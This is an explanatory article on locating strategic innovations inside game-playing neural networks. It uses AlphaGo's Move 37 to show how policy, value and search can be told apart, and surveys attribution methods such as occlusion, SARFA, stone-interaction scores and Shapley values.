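# Locating Strategic Innovations Inside Game-Playing Neural Networks

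## How game-playing networks choose moves, and what happened with Move 37

Neural networks that learn board games such as Go and chess now play better than any person, and experts did not expect some of their strongest moves. A strategic innovation is a sound move or plan that the network prefers but that strong human players would rarely have chosen or explained beforehand. A network computes many thousands of numbers to turn a board position into a move. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, try to find which of these numbers represent the innovation and whether the move depends on them. Games suit this work because the rules are exact, every game has a result, and people have for centuries written down what they know about good play.

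### Move 37

The best-known case is from a game of Go played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, was playing the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo played Black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge.

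Players count lines from the edge of the board. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, explains that teachers allow a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. The rule reflects what each line is worth. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a proverb that the fourth line brings influence, meaning power over the surrounding area, the third brings territory, and the second brings defeat. A shoulder hit on the fifth line pushes the opponent along the fourth, giving them a strip of secure territory one line deeper than usual in exchange for influence in the centre that may never turn into points.

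Michael Redmond, the American professional who commented on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise". According to Silver, some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Lucas Baker was narrating the game for colleagues in DeepMind's London office. One of them, Marc Lanctot, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker paused, then spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. Lee called himself "speechless" at the press conference, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). In a statement on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

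Hassabis (2026), who co-founded DeepMind, calls Move 37 decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Commentators at the time gave the move less credit. Redmond thought the game was close until Lee played a few slack moves in the middle, and the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the loss on mistakes Lee made in overtime. Better evidence for the move came later, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, an independent Go engine. KataGo would have inserted one exchange of stones first and then played on the same point.

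Some check of this kind is necessary because a surprising move may be a mistake rather than a discovery, and a spectator can't always tell which. Silver said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge that could spoil its play for tens of moves.

### The one-in-10,000 estimate

Shortly after the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Redmond had heard that a programmer looked through the files and found odds of about one in ten thousand for "playing that move", with no mention of humans. An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture attributes the number to AlphaGo's own calculations. None of these accounts identifies which network produced the number.

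AlphaGo's design points to one network, the policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained it on 30 million positions from expert games on an internet Go server to predict the human player's move. AlphaGo's search then used the same probabilities as its starting guide to which moves deserved attention. Each probability was therefore both a forecast of human play and the search's initial weight for the move, which would explain why people describe it both ways.

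That paper covers the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* says the version that played Lee had larger networks, longer training and a different source of games for the value network, but was otherwise similar in most regards. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, gave a matching description just after the match in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said that a policy network that mimics human experts guides the search, and that the search can override it.

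The one-in-10,000 estimate is almost certainly the human-trained policy network's forecast of how often players like those in its training data would choose that point in that position. It is not a count from actual games, and it does not measure how good the move was. With at most 36 stones on the board, at least 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have picked this one about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate was roughly a thirtieth of that probability.

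The exact figure deserves less trust than the order of magnitude. On positions held back from training, the published network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the network predicts common moves well, but it hardly tests whether a probability of 0.0001 should have been 0.001. A human did play a move with the same estimate two games later, when Lee's move 78 won him the only game AlphaGo lost in the match.

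DeepMind also had a policy network that it had improved through self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. This network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. But the human-trained network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is presumably because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on a single best one. If the self-play network had worked better in the search, the files would not have contained a forecast of human play to look up.

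### From a board position to a move

A network receives the position as numbers, which for Go form a stack of 19-by-19 grids. One grid might hold a 1 wherever Black has a stone and a 0 everywhere else, and others hold earlier positions. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, which are adjustable values set during training. It then adds up the products and usually turns negative sums into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. The numbers a layer computes for a position are its activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations change with every position. Most of the methods for locating an idea work on activations.

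AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer computed the numbers for each point from a small neighbourhood around it, using the same weights across the whole board. Information from distant stones reached a point only after several layers. The version that played Lee computed 256 numbers per point in each layer, or 92,416 for the whole board.

The network ends in two outputs. A policy head gives each legal move a probability, and a value head predicts the result as a single number, near +1 if the player to move should win and near −1 if that player should lose. AlphaGo used a separate network for each output. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, the subject of the second paper, combined them into one network with two heads, so both outputs draw on the same activations.

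The program does not simply play the policy head's favourite. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores lines of play from the current position, one line per simulation. At each position s along the line the search picks the move a with the largest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value of all the lines tried so far through that move. U is a bonus for exploration:

U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

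Here P is the policy head's probability, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and k sets how much the search explores. A move with high probability and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks with each visit until the average value dominates. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds it to the tree with fresh probabilities for its moves. The search then uses the resulting value to update Q for every move along the line. (The original AlphaGo averaged this value with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game; AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts.) In match play the program then makes the move with the most visits. This can be a move that the policy head rated as very unlikely, if the lines through it kept returning high values.

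Search makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program may therefore play strong moves that the network would not have found alone.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It began with random weights and played itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. From every position the training procedure kept two targets: π, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and z, the eventual winner. It then adjusted the weights θ to reduce

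loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value v towards the actual result, the sum pulls the policy p towards the search's distribution of visits, and the last term keeps the weights small. Because the search usually picks stronger moves than the policy alone, copying the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. During training it found the standard corner sequences of professional play, and later preferred variations that people had not known. Human players learn about ladders, a kind of capturing sequence, as beginners, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late in training.

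This kind of training changes what the policy head's probability means. AlphaGo's policy head predicted a human's move, while AlphaGo Zero's predicts the move that the program's own search will choose. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours. A probability of one in 10,000 from a self-taught network would not measure how likely a person is to play the move, so measuring human surprise requires a separate model of human players.

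### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

Two descendants of this design appear in most of the experiments on locating ideas. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, applies one self-play algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017)

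 reports that it started from random play, knew only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, so its network had to steer the search towards the lines that mattered. It first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, according to Google DeepMind (2018). AlphaZero is closed: DeepMind has not released the trained network, and outsiders can study its activations only by working with the company.

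Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero for chess. Its early networks were convolutional like AlphaZero's, and newer ones are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Monroe and Chalmers trained several of these transformers, and their paper *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) attributes the change to the long range of chess pieces. A bishop can affect play on the far side of the board, but a convolutional network needs several layers to carry that information across. Their transformer represents each of the 64 squares with its own token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a square draw information directly from any other square. Most of the attention heads, the units that perform this operation, turned out to follow the movement of a particular piece.

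Their largest model has 15 layers, 243 million weights and 1,024 numbers per square, and learned from 500 million self-play games. It solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles by playing the policy head's top move without search, compared with 61.0% for AlphaZero's policy head. The layout makes it easier to look for an idea inside the network because every activation belongs to a particular square, although the information stored there is not necessarily about that square.

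### Looking inside the network

In one of Monroe and Chalmers's examples, from a game between Lc0 and Stockfish, Black could trap White's rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. The model assigned this push a probability of 37%, higher than any other move. When the researchers removed White's pawn from b2, which ruins the trap, the probability fell to 4.76%. The question is where in the network, if anywhere, the idea that the rook can be trapped is represented.

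The 1,024 activations for one square define a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed list w of 1,024 numbers, and the dot product w · x measures how far the activations x point in that direction. Many methods use the working assumption that networks store ideas as directions, so that, for example, w · x would be large when a rook is in danger of being trapped and small otherwise. But a network could store an idea in a more complicated form that no single direction captures.

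An idea often doesn't have its own neuron, meaning one of the 1,024 numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Only 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular in this space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and two random directions typically overlap by only about 3%. Features that rarely occur together can share the space with little interference, but one neuron may then respond to several unrelated patterns.

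A probe is a small model that learns to predict a labelled property from activations. To build one here, a researcher would label thousands of positions by whether a rook is trapped, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Accurate predictions on the test positions show that the information is present in the activations, though the probe may also pick up something that tends to accompany trapped rooks, such as a crowded queenside.

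The remaining tools interfere with the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher could record the activations with the pawn on b2, copy some of them into the run without it, and see whether the probability of the push rises from 4.76% back towards 37%. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations to see whether the network's choice changes as expected.

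### Playing an idea, representing it, and acting on it

The claim that a network plays an idea is a claim about its output. The 37% for the pawn push is enough to support that claim, and the drop when the pawn is removed shows that the output depends on that pawn. Neither number shows how the network arrives at the move. The network might use a general concept of trapped pieces, or just a stock response to this arrangement of pawns.

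Showing that the network represents the idea of a trapped rook requires evidence from its activations, such as a probe that recognises trapped rooks in new positions, including ones without the patterns that usually accompany them. Even if a probe can do this, the policy head may never use the information.

It is a stronger claim to say that the representation causes the move, and supporting it requires an intervention. If removing the trapped-rook direction makes the push less likely, while removing a random direction of similar size does not, the representation probably helps cause the push. The random direction is needed as a comparison because a large enough disturbance anywhere can ruin a network's play.

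The public evidence about Move 37 consists of the move itself, the low probability the policy network assigned to it, and what the developers said about the search. This shows that AlphaGo as a whole played the idea. But DeepMind's accounts of the game include no activations, so they don't establish whether either of AlphaGo's networks represented the idea, or whether such a representation led AlphaGo to play on the fifth line.

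## Choosing a move to study and checking whether the network or the search found it

Before looking inside a network, a researcher needs a move worth explaining, which should be both good and surprising by some stated measure. It also helps to know whether the move came from the network or the search, because a move that appears only after a long tree search may not correspond to anything in a single pass of the network. These checks use only the program's outputs, so they take little effort compared with analyzing activations.

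### Measuring surprise

The simplest baseline is a database of human games. Opening positions recur, so the researcher can count how often people chose the move. By move 37 of a Go game, the full board position is usually new, so every move has a count of zero. The researcher then has to count a smaller pattern, such as shoulder hits on the fifth line, and the result depends on how much of the surrounding board the pattern includes.

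A network trained to imitate people avoids the zero counts because it gives every legal move a probability in any position, but those probabilities depend on which people it imitates. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 160,000 internet games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top ranks on that server. Over a third were handicap games. The estimate of one in 10,000 for Move 37 therefore compares AlphaGo with strong internet players, not with Lee Sedol's professional rivals.

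The date of the games matters too. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio et al., 2026) measured how strongly the fates of separate groups and contested areas depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019, so recent games could make a move from 2016 look more normal than it was. *Matilda* (2026) uses a KataGo network that predicts the move of an amateur of a given rank or a professional of a given era. Such a network, with the era set just before the match, would be a fairer baseline for Move 37.

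An earlier checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) can also serve as the baseline. Researchers have selected positions where two AlphaZero checkpoints disagree. Such a disagreement shows that a move is new to the network, but people may already know it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned ladders late in training, although people had known them for centuries.

Moves with a tiny probability are also played more often than their individual probabilities suggest, because there are many of them. Suppose 200 of the legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of one in 10,000. A person will then play one of them on 2% of turns. Most of these will be mistakes.

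### Checking that the move is sound

The obvious way to check a move is to let the same program search for longer. The researcher should force the program to play the move, search the resulting position, and then do the same for each serious alternative with the same number of simulations. Otherwise, nearly all the simulations go to the moves the program already favours, and an unlikely move's average value over three visits is almost useless.

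A longer search can repeat the original error because the same network evaluates all the new positions. A separately trained engine provides a better check, though engines trained in similar ways can share weaknesses. Modern Go programs have trouble judging very large fights and have blind spots for unusual shapes, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo on the trading firm Jane Street's blog. To make KataGo useful on one hard problem, its developers started extra self-play games from positions in that problem, including past human attempts at a solution, without giving the program the move people believed to be best. Few studies will do this extra training, but innovations often involve unusual shapes, where an engine's evaluation is least reliable.

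The size of a move's advantage over the alternative also matters, because when two moves are equally good, there may be no strategic reason to prefer one. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) used language models to explain why an engine prefers one chess move to another. They kept only positions where Stockfish rated the best move 0.75 to 1.25 pawns ahead (roughly a 57–61% chance of winning) and the alternative at least 0.75 pawns lower.

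### How the search can overrule the policy

A sound and surprising move can come from the policy head, the value head or the search. Separating these requires a closer look at the rule by which the search adds a move's average value to its exploration bonus. Programmers call this rule PUCT, for "predictor upper confidence bound applied to trees". Written as one score for a move a, it is:

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

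The symbols are as before, and N is the total number of visits in the position. P(a), the policy head's probability for move a, is called the move's prior.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose k is 2. Move A, the policy's top choice, has a prior of 0.9 and leads to an even game, so its value stays at 0. Move B has a prior of only 0.001, but every line through it returns a value of +0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The other moves lose quickly and get a negligible number of visits. Unvisited moves start with a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero.

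At first only the bonus matters, and A's is 900 times larger. Each visit to A shrinks its bonus, while B's bonus grows with the square root of the total. After 900 visits to A, the scores are:

A: 0 + 2 × 0.9 × 30 / 901 = 0.0599

B: 0 + 2 × 0.001 × 30 / 1 = 0.0600

The search now tries B for the first time and gets back +0.2. B's score jumps to about 0.23, and the next several thousand simulations all go to B. The program plays the move with the most visits, so its choice depends on when the search stops:

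| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 0 | A |
| 1,600 | 900 | 700 | A |
| 3,200 | 900 | 2,300 | B |

After 1,600 simulations, move A has the most visits, but move B has the highest value. Silver and colleagues report that the match version of AlphaGo kept searching when the most visited move and the highest-value move differed.

When B gets its first visit depends heavily on its prior and on A's value. With a prior of one in 10,000, B would first be visited after about 9,000 visits to A. With the original prior but A worth +0.1 instead of 0, it would take about 4,100, because the search treats an untried move as even, which is worse than A. A researcher who runs one search, sees no visits to B and concludes that the program rejects the move may have stopped the search too early.

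### Telling policy, value and search apart

Three measurements are enough to distinguish the possibilities. The researcher first reads the policy head's probability for the move without search, averaging over the board's eight rotations and reflections because the network's output may differ slightly between them. The researcher then reads the value head's prediction for the position after each legal move, flipping the sign because it is now the opponent's turn. Finally, the researcher runs searches of increasing length, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, and records Q and the number of visits for each candidate.

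Silver and colleagues published this kind of breakdown for a single AlphaGo move in an informal game against Fan Hui. It includes the value network's estimate for each resulting position, the policy's probabilities, the share of visits, and the search's predicted line of play. It also includes Q calculated in two ways, using only the value network and using only rollouts (fast playouts to the end of the game).

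If the policy already prefers the move, researchers can look for the cause in the network's activations for the position before the move. The network produces this preference without search, so its cause must lie in the computation that leads to the policy head.

Sometimes the policy gives the move a low probability, but the value head rates the resulting position higher than those the alternative moves lead to. The relevant activations are then on the path to the value head, for the position after the move. A researcher who studied only the position before the move could miss the idea. In a network with two heads, such as AlphaGo Zero's, the shared layers' activations for the earlier position may still contain the information, without much effect on the policy.

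The idea is harder to locate when neither the policy head nor the value head favours the move and Q rises only as the search goes deeper. The researcher can follow the main line to the position where the value prediction jumps and study the network there. In some cases there may be no jump, and the advantage may come from many small differences across thousands of positions, with no single pass of the network representing the whole plan. The idea would then be in the search tree, and methods that read activations would not find it in one place.

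### How self-play moves a discovery into the policy

This classification applies to one checkpoint and can change with further training. In the example above, AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move would be too few for B to become the most visited move. Silver and colleagues mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the start of each search to keep such moves from being ignored permanently.

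Suppose the noise in one game gives B a share of 10% and A almost nothing. B's prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026, and A's falls to 0.675. B gets its first visit after 26 visits to A and ends with more than 1,300 of the 1,600 simulations. Training pulls the policy towards these proportions of visits, so the target for B is above 80%, where the policy had given it 0.1%.

One such game changes the weights very little. But as the policy's probability for similar moves rises, later searches try them sooner, even when the noise doesn't favour them, and produce more training targets that do. A move that only search could find in an early checkpoint may be the policy's most probable move in a later one. Running the same position through a series of checkpoints shows roughly when the change happened, and a researcher can compare the activations before and after it.

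### Applying the checks to Move 37

AlphaGo's policy did not go through this process. Silver and colleagues describe using the network trained on human games to provide the priors in the search, and the network improved by self-play to generate games for training the value network.

The estimate of one in 10,000 very likely came from this network. If it did, the policy did not prefer Move 37. The policy may still have represented something relevant to the move, because a network might well need to recognise shoulder hits on the fifth line to predict that strong players avoid them. But something else had to raise Move 37 above the alternatives, and the candidates are the value network, the rollouts and the search that combined them.

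*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post, argues that the value network was responsible for the move. According to the post, the move needed a very high value to overcome its low prior, and that value must have come from self-play because the rollout policy had learned from human games. The value network is a good candidate because, for the match with Lee, DeepMind trained it on the results of fast games that the whole of AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated the process several times. The network had therefore learned from moves that the human-trained policy would seldom have chosen.

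The argument isn't conclusive, though. A rollout plays on from a position the search has already reached and returns the winner of that simulated game, so it can show that Move 37 works even if its human-like player would be unlikely to choose the move. The published AlphaGo gave rollouts and the value network equal weight. A high Q can also come from positions many moves later, even if the value network did not rate the position right after the move highly. The value did not have to be very high, either. In the invented example, a modest advantage was enough once the search had tried the move. The prior inside the tree may also have been somewhat larger than one in 10,000, because AlphaGo adjusted the policy's probabilities with a temperature setting, which can flatten them.

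The first test would be to run AlphaGo's value network on the positions after Move 37 and after the main alternatives. Outsiders can't do this because DeepMind has not released the weights. DeepMind also does not appear to have published the kind of breakdown for Move 37 that it gave for the Fan Hui game.

Open networks such as KataGo and Leela Zero, a re-creation of AlphaGo Zero, can help with related questions, including whether the move was sound and who will control each part of the board. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to estimate territory in a position 38 moves later in the same game, and found that Leela Zero's estimates were broadly consistent. Because the two networks were trained separately, their agreement suggests that such estimates reflect the game more than the quirks of one engine.

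AI Sensei's analysis showed that KataGo supports Move 37, but KataGo's evaluation makes the move less dramatic. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives it a policy probability of about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the figure reported for AlphaGo. KataGo also rates other moves as about equally good, and the balance of the game hardly changes over the next few moves. Move 37 therefore passes the test for soundness, but it was not the only good move, and a study that asks why it was better than every alternative would start from a false premise.

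The 25% also shows the limit of using KataGo as a substitute for AlphaGo. KataGo's policy learned from its own search, not from people, and it already gives the move serious weight, so it is sensible to look for the idea in the position before the move is played. Finding it there would show that a self-taught Go network can represent the idea, but not which part of AlphaGo produced the move in 2016.

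As of December 2026, no published work appears to locate Move 37 inside any network. The nearest is by Press and Golubev, who compare Move 37 with KataGo's three top alternatives. They look for board patterns that tend to follow one move and not another, and they state that their method does not test whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) analysed a trained AlphaGo Zero model to find which parts of the input work together to produce a move. They present this as a general way to explain moves, not as a study of Move 37.

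### Why one position is not enough

Even with full access to the right network, researchers could not identify an idea from Move 37 alone. The position contains a shoulder hit, a stone on the fifth line, a chance to build influence in the centre, and a particular arrangement of 36 earlier moves. A direction in the activations that is active in this position could represent any of these, or something unrelated to the move.

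The chess experiment by Press and Golubev shows how easily an explanation can be based on the wrong feature of a position. They gave language models four positions that followed a good move and four that followed a weaker one. They asked the models to separate the two groups with a motif, which is a yes-or-no property written as a short program. They then tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight of these were "nearby negatives", where the game began with the good move but the player later threw the advantage away. These positions look much like the good ones, so a motif based on superficial details will usually fail on them.

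One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Another, from its Fable 5, checked for queens on two particular squares. Both fitted the examples the models had seen, but they also fitted every nearby negative. A motif's score was its accuracy on the worst of the three groups, so both scored zero. With direct prompting, the best of eight models averaged 17.3%. When the models first built up a stock of motifs, tested on 200,000 other positions, the best average rose to 29.6%. These motifs describe boards, not activations, but a researcher who fits a direction to a few positions runs the same risk.

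A study of the idea behind Move 37 would start from many positions in which a fifth-line shoulder hit is sound and surprising. It would pair each one with a version in which a small change, such as an extra white stone in the centre, makes the move bad. It should also include sound shoulder hits on the third and fourth lines, to separate the general technique from whatever justifies playing it on the fifth. Rotations and reflections of a position do not count as new examples. The researcher should set some positions aside before looking at any activations, so that a proposed representation can be tested on boards not used to find it.

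## Finding which pieces and stones a move depends on

After finding that a network prefers a sound and surprising move, a researcher can look for the parts of the board that the preference depends on. Attribution methods score each piece or stone by its contribution to an output. Many of them produce saliency maps, which colour the input by importance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides these methods into those that change the input, those that use gradients and those that read the network's attention. Changing the input suits board games best, because a piece is either on a square or not. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input number, but the pieces on a board can't change by tiny amounts.

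### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, removes a piece, runs the network again and records how far the probability of the move falls:

drop(i) = P(move | board) − P(move | board without piece i)

Monroe and Chalmers did this only for the b2 pawn in their trapped-rook example. Making a full map means repeating the step for every piece except the kings, which takes at most 30 extra runs per chess position.

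In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) made such maps for an image-generating model they had trained to mark the best move on pictures of chess puzzles. In one puzzle the model sacrificed a rook on h6, which forces mate in three. Its choice depended on the queen, which gives the final checks, and on a bishop and a pawn that cover the king's escape squares. When the researchers added a white bishop on c3, which guards h8 and so allows immediate mate there, the model switched to that mate. Its choice now depended most on the new bishop and on Black's pawn on g6, which blocks the king's only escape.

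Moves also depended on the relevant pieces across many puzzles. Removing an enemy piece that could be won lowered the strength of the chosen move by 0.67, against 0.05 for other enemy pieces. The model gave the winnable piece slightly more attention than the others, but it did so even before any chess training, so its attention did not show this dependence.

### Scoring pieces for one particular move

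A piece can matter to the position without mattering to the move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which White's bishop goes to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so earlier methods marked it as important.

Their method, SARFA, works from Q(a), the engine's value for each legal move a. A softmax turns these values into relative preferences, and Δp is the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears:

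P(chosen) = exp Q(chosen) / Σ exp Q(a)

Δp = P(chosen) before − P(chosen) after

This measures specificity, because a change that affects all moves equally leaves the shares alone. For relevance, the method takes the preferences among the *other* moves and computes D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions after and before the removal. D is zero if the other moves keep their relative shares. The saliency S is then the harmonic mean of the two parts:

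K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen move has a value of 5 and each of 20 other moves has a value of 1.

| Piece removed | Effect on the values | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Every move falls by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | The chosen move falls to 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Pawn | One other move rises to 6 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The pawn matters only because it holds back a rival move. The relevance term lowers the pawn's score from 0.65 but does not remove it from the map. The scores also depend on the units of Q, so the same formula behaves very differently when Q is measured in hundredths of a pawn than when it lies between −1 and +1.

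Puri and colleagues asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, which means that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one about 92% of the time. They also gave fifteen puzzles to forty weaker players, who solved 57% without a map and 72% with SARFA's. With maps from two earlier methods they solved only 41% and 25%. (Puri and colleagues describe the last of these maps as marginally better than none, which their own figures contradict.)

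These chess results come from Stockfish 10, which used search and a hand-written evaluation function but no neural network. For the Go program MiniGo and a Leela network, the paper offers only example maps. Agreement with experts is also a doubtful test for strategic innovations, because the pieces that matter may be the ones experts overlook.

### Interactions between stones

Occlusion fails when stones are redundant. If either of two stones is enough to save a group, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores sets of stones. It studies KataGo's value network and defines the output v as the log-odds of a White win, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 in an even game.

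For a set of stones S, the AND interaction is the part of the output that appears only when all the stones in S are present:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the output when only the stones in T remain, and |S| is the number of stones in S. Take white stones A and B and a black stone C, with invented outputs:

| Stones kept | v | Interaction of that set |
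|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0 |
| A, C | −0.1 | 0 |
| B, C | −0.2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The last entry is 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. No pair has any effect beyond the sum of its stones' individual effects, but the three stones together do, as they might if A and B trapped C. This shape raises White's chance of winning from 55% to 77%.

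An OR interaction covers stones that can replace one another. If N is the full set of stones under study:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N without T), summed over every subset T of S

Suppose any one of three stones raises v from 0 to 1, and adding the others changes nothing. Describing this with AND interactions takes seven terms: +1 for each stone, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. A single OR interaction of +1 describes the same effect.

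Zhou and colleagues cannot read from the network how much of its output belongs to each type, so they choose the split that minimises the total size of all the interactions. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added stone, they analyse only ten stones per board, five of each colour, and leave the rest in place as background. That still requires 1,024 versions of each board.

Many of these versions have far more stones of one colour than the other, which rarely happens in real games. On such boards the network's output flattens out, and the formula turns this into spurious interactions among many stones. To reduce these, Zhou and colleagues subtract a fitted correction for each difference in stone count. They can also add a penalty on interactions of six or more stones.

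About 100 to 250 interactions were then usually enough to explain the score of one board. A close fit means little on its own, since AND and OR interactions can reproduce any set of 1,024 outputs exactly. Over 90% of the interactions had small effects, which is more informative, though the fitting procedure itself tends to produce such sparse results. In one comparison, three shapes of three stones each reappeared on a second board, but a shape of eight stones did not.

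Since 100 interactions are still too many to study, the researchers looked for coalitions, groups of stones that recur in several interactions. They picked 50 coalitions by hand with guidance from professional Go players. A coalition's score is the sum of all interactions that contain it, each multiplied by the coalition's share of the stones in that interaction.

Some scores matched the players' judgement. In one game, adding a white stone to a shape lowered White's score, and the players agreed the stone had little value. In another, a white stone that protected four others scored higher than one the players also thought much less useful. In a third, a stone added to an already sufficient shape wasted a move.

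The players could not explain some of the other scores. In the third game, one group of three stones scored +1.00, in White's favour, while another group that shared two of those stones scored −1.15, in Black's. Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new insights into Go, but the scores could equally come from the unnatural boards or from the choice of split. The players were co-authors who had helped to choose the coalitions, and nobody tested whether the puzzling shapes led to better play. The study also explains the value of a position, not the choice of a move. To apply the method to a surprising move, a researcher could replace v with the log-odds that the policy head gives that move.

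### Different baselines give different maps

Shapley values reduce the interactions to one score per stone by dividing each interaction equally among its members. In the three-stone example, A gets 0.73, B gets 0.63 and C gets −0.17, which add up to the board's v of 1.2. C's presence helps White, since removing C alone lowers v from 1.2 to 0.7, but its negative score would wrongly imply that it helps Black.

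Both numbers are correct, but they compare the board with different baselines. Occlusion removes one stone from the full board, while a Shapley value averages the stone's effect over every possible set of other stones, including the empty set. Spinnato (2025) warns of this difference in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, which applies Shapley values to chess with the two bare kings as the baseline. In one position, a trapped black rook scored 0.32 and a free white rook 0.56, as a player would expect. The scores also vary with the engine. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, a white rook scored well above the black queen when Stockfish evaluated the position, but the two scored about equally when Leela did.

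Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for more than about 14 pieces, so they have to be estimated in a crowded middlegame. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check such estimates. In that game, the method in *EXPOSURE* (2026) ranked cells by their effect on a trained agent's expected return more accurately than competing methods, though only slightly so against a random opponent.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of the conflict over stone C. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values meet both conditions. Suppose someone uses these scores to decide how a model responds to a change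 in one feature. Over all sufficiently flexible models, the guaranteed accuracy satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The proof builds two models that respond in opposite ways near the input but behave differently far away, by just enough to give the feature the same score. In experiments with neural networks on real data, Shapley values also performed close to chance.

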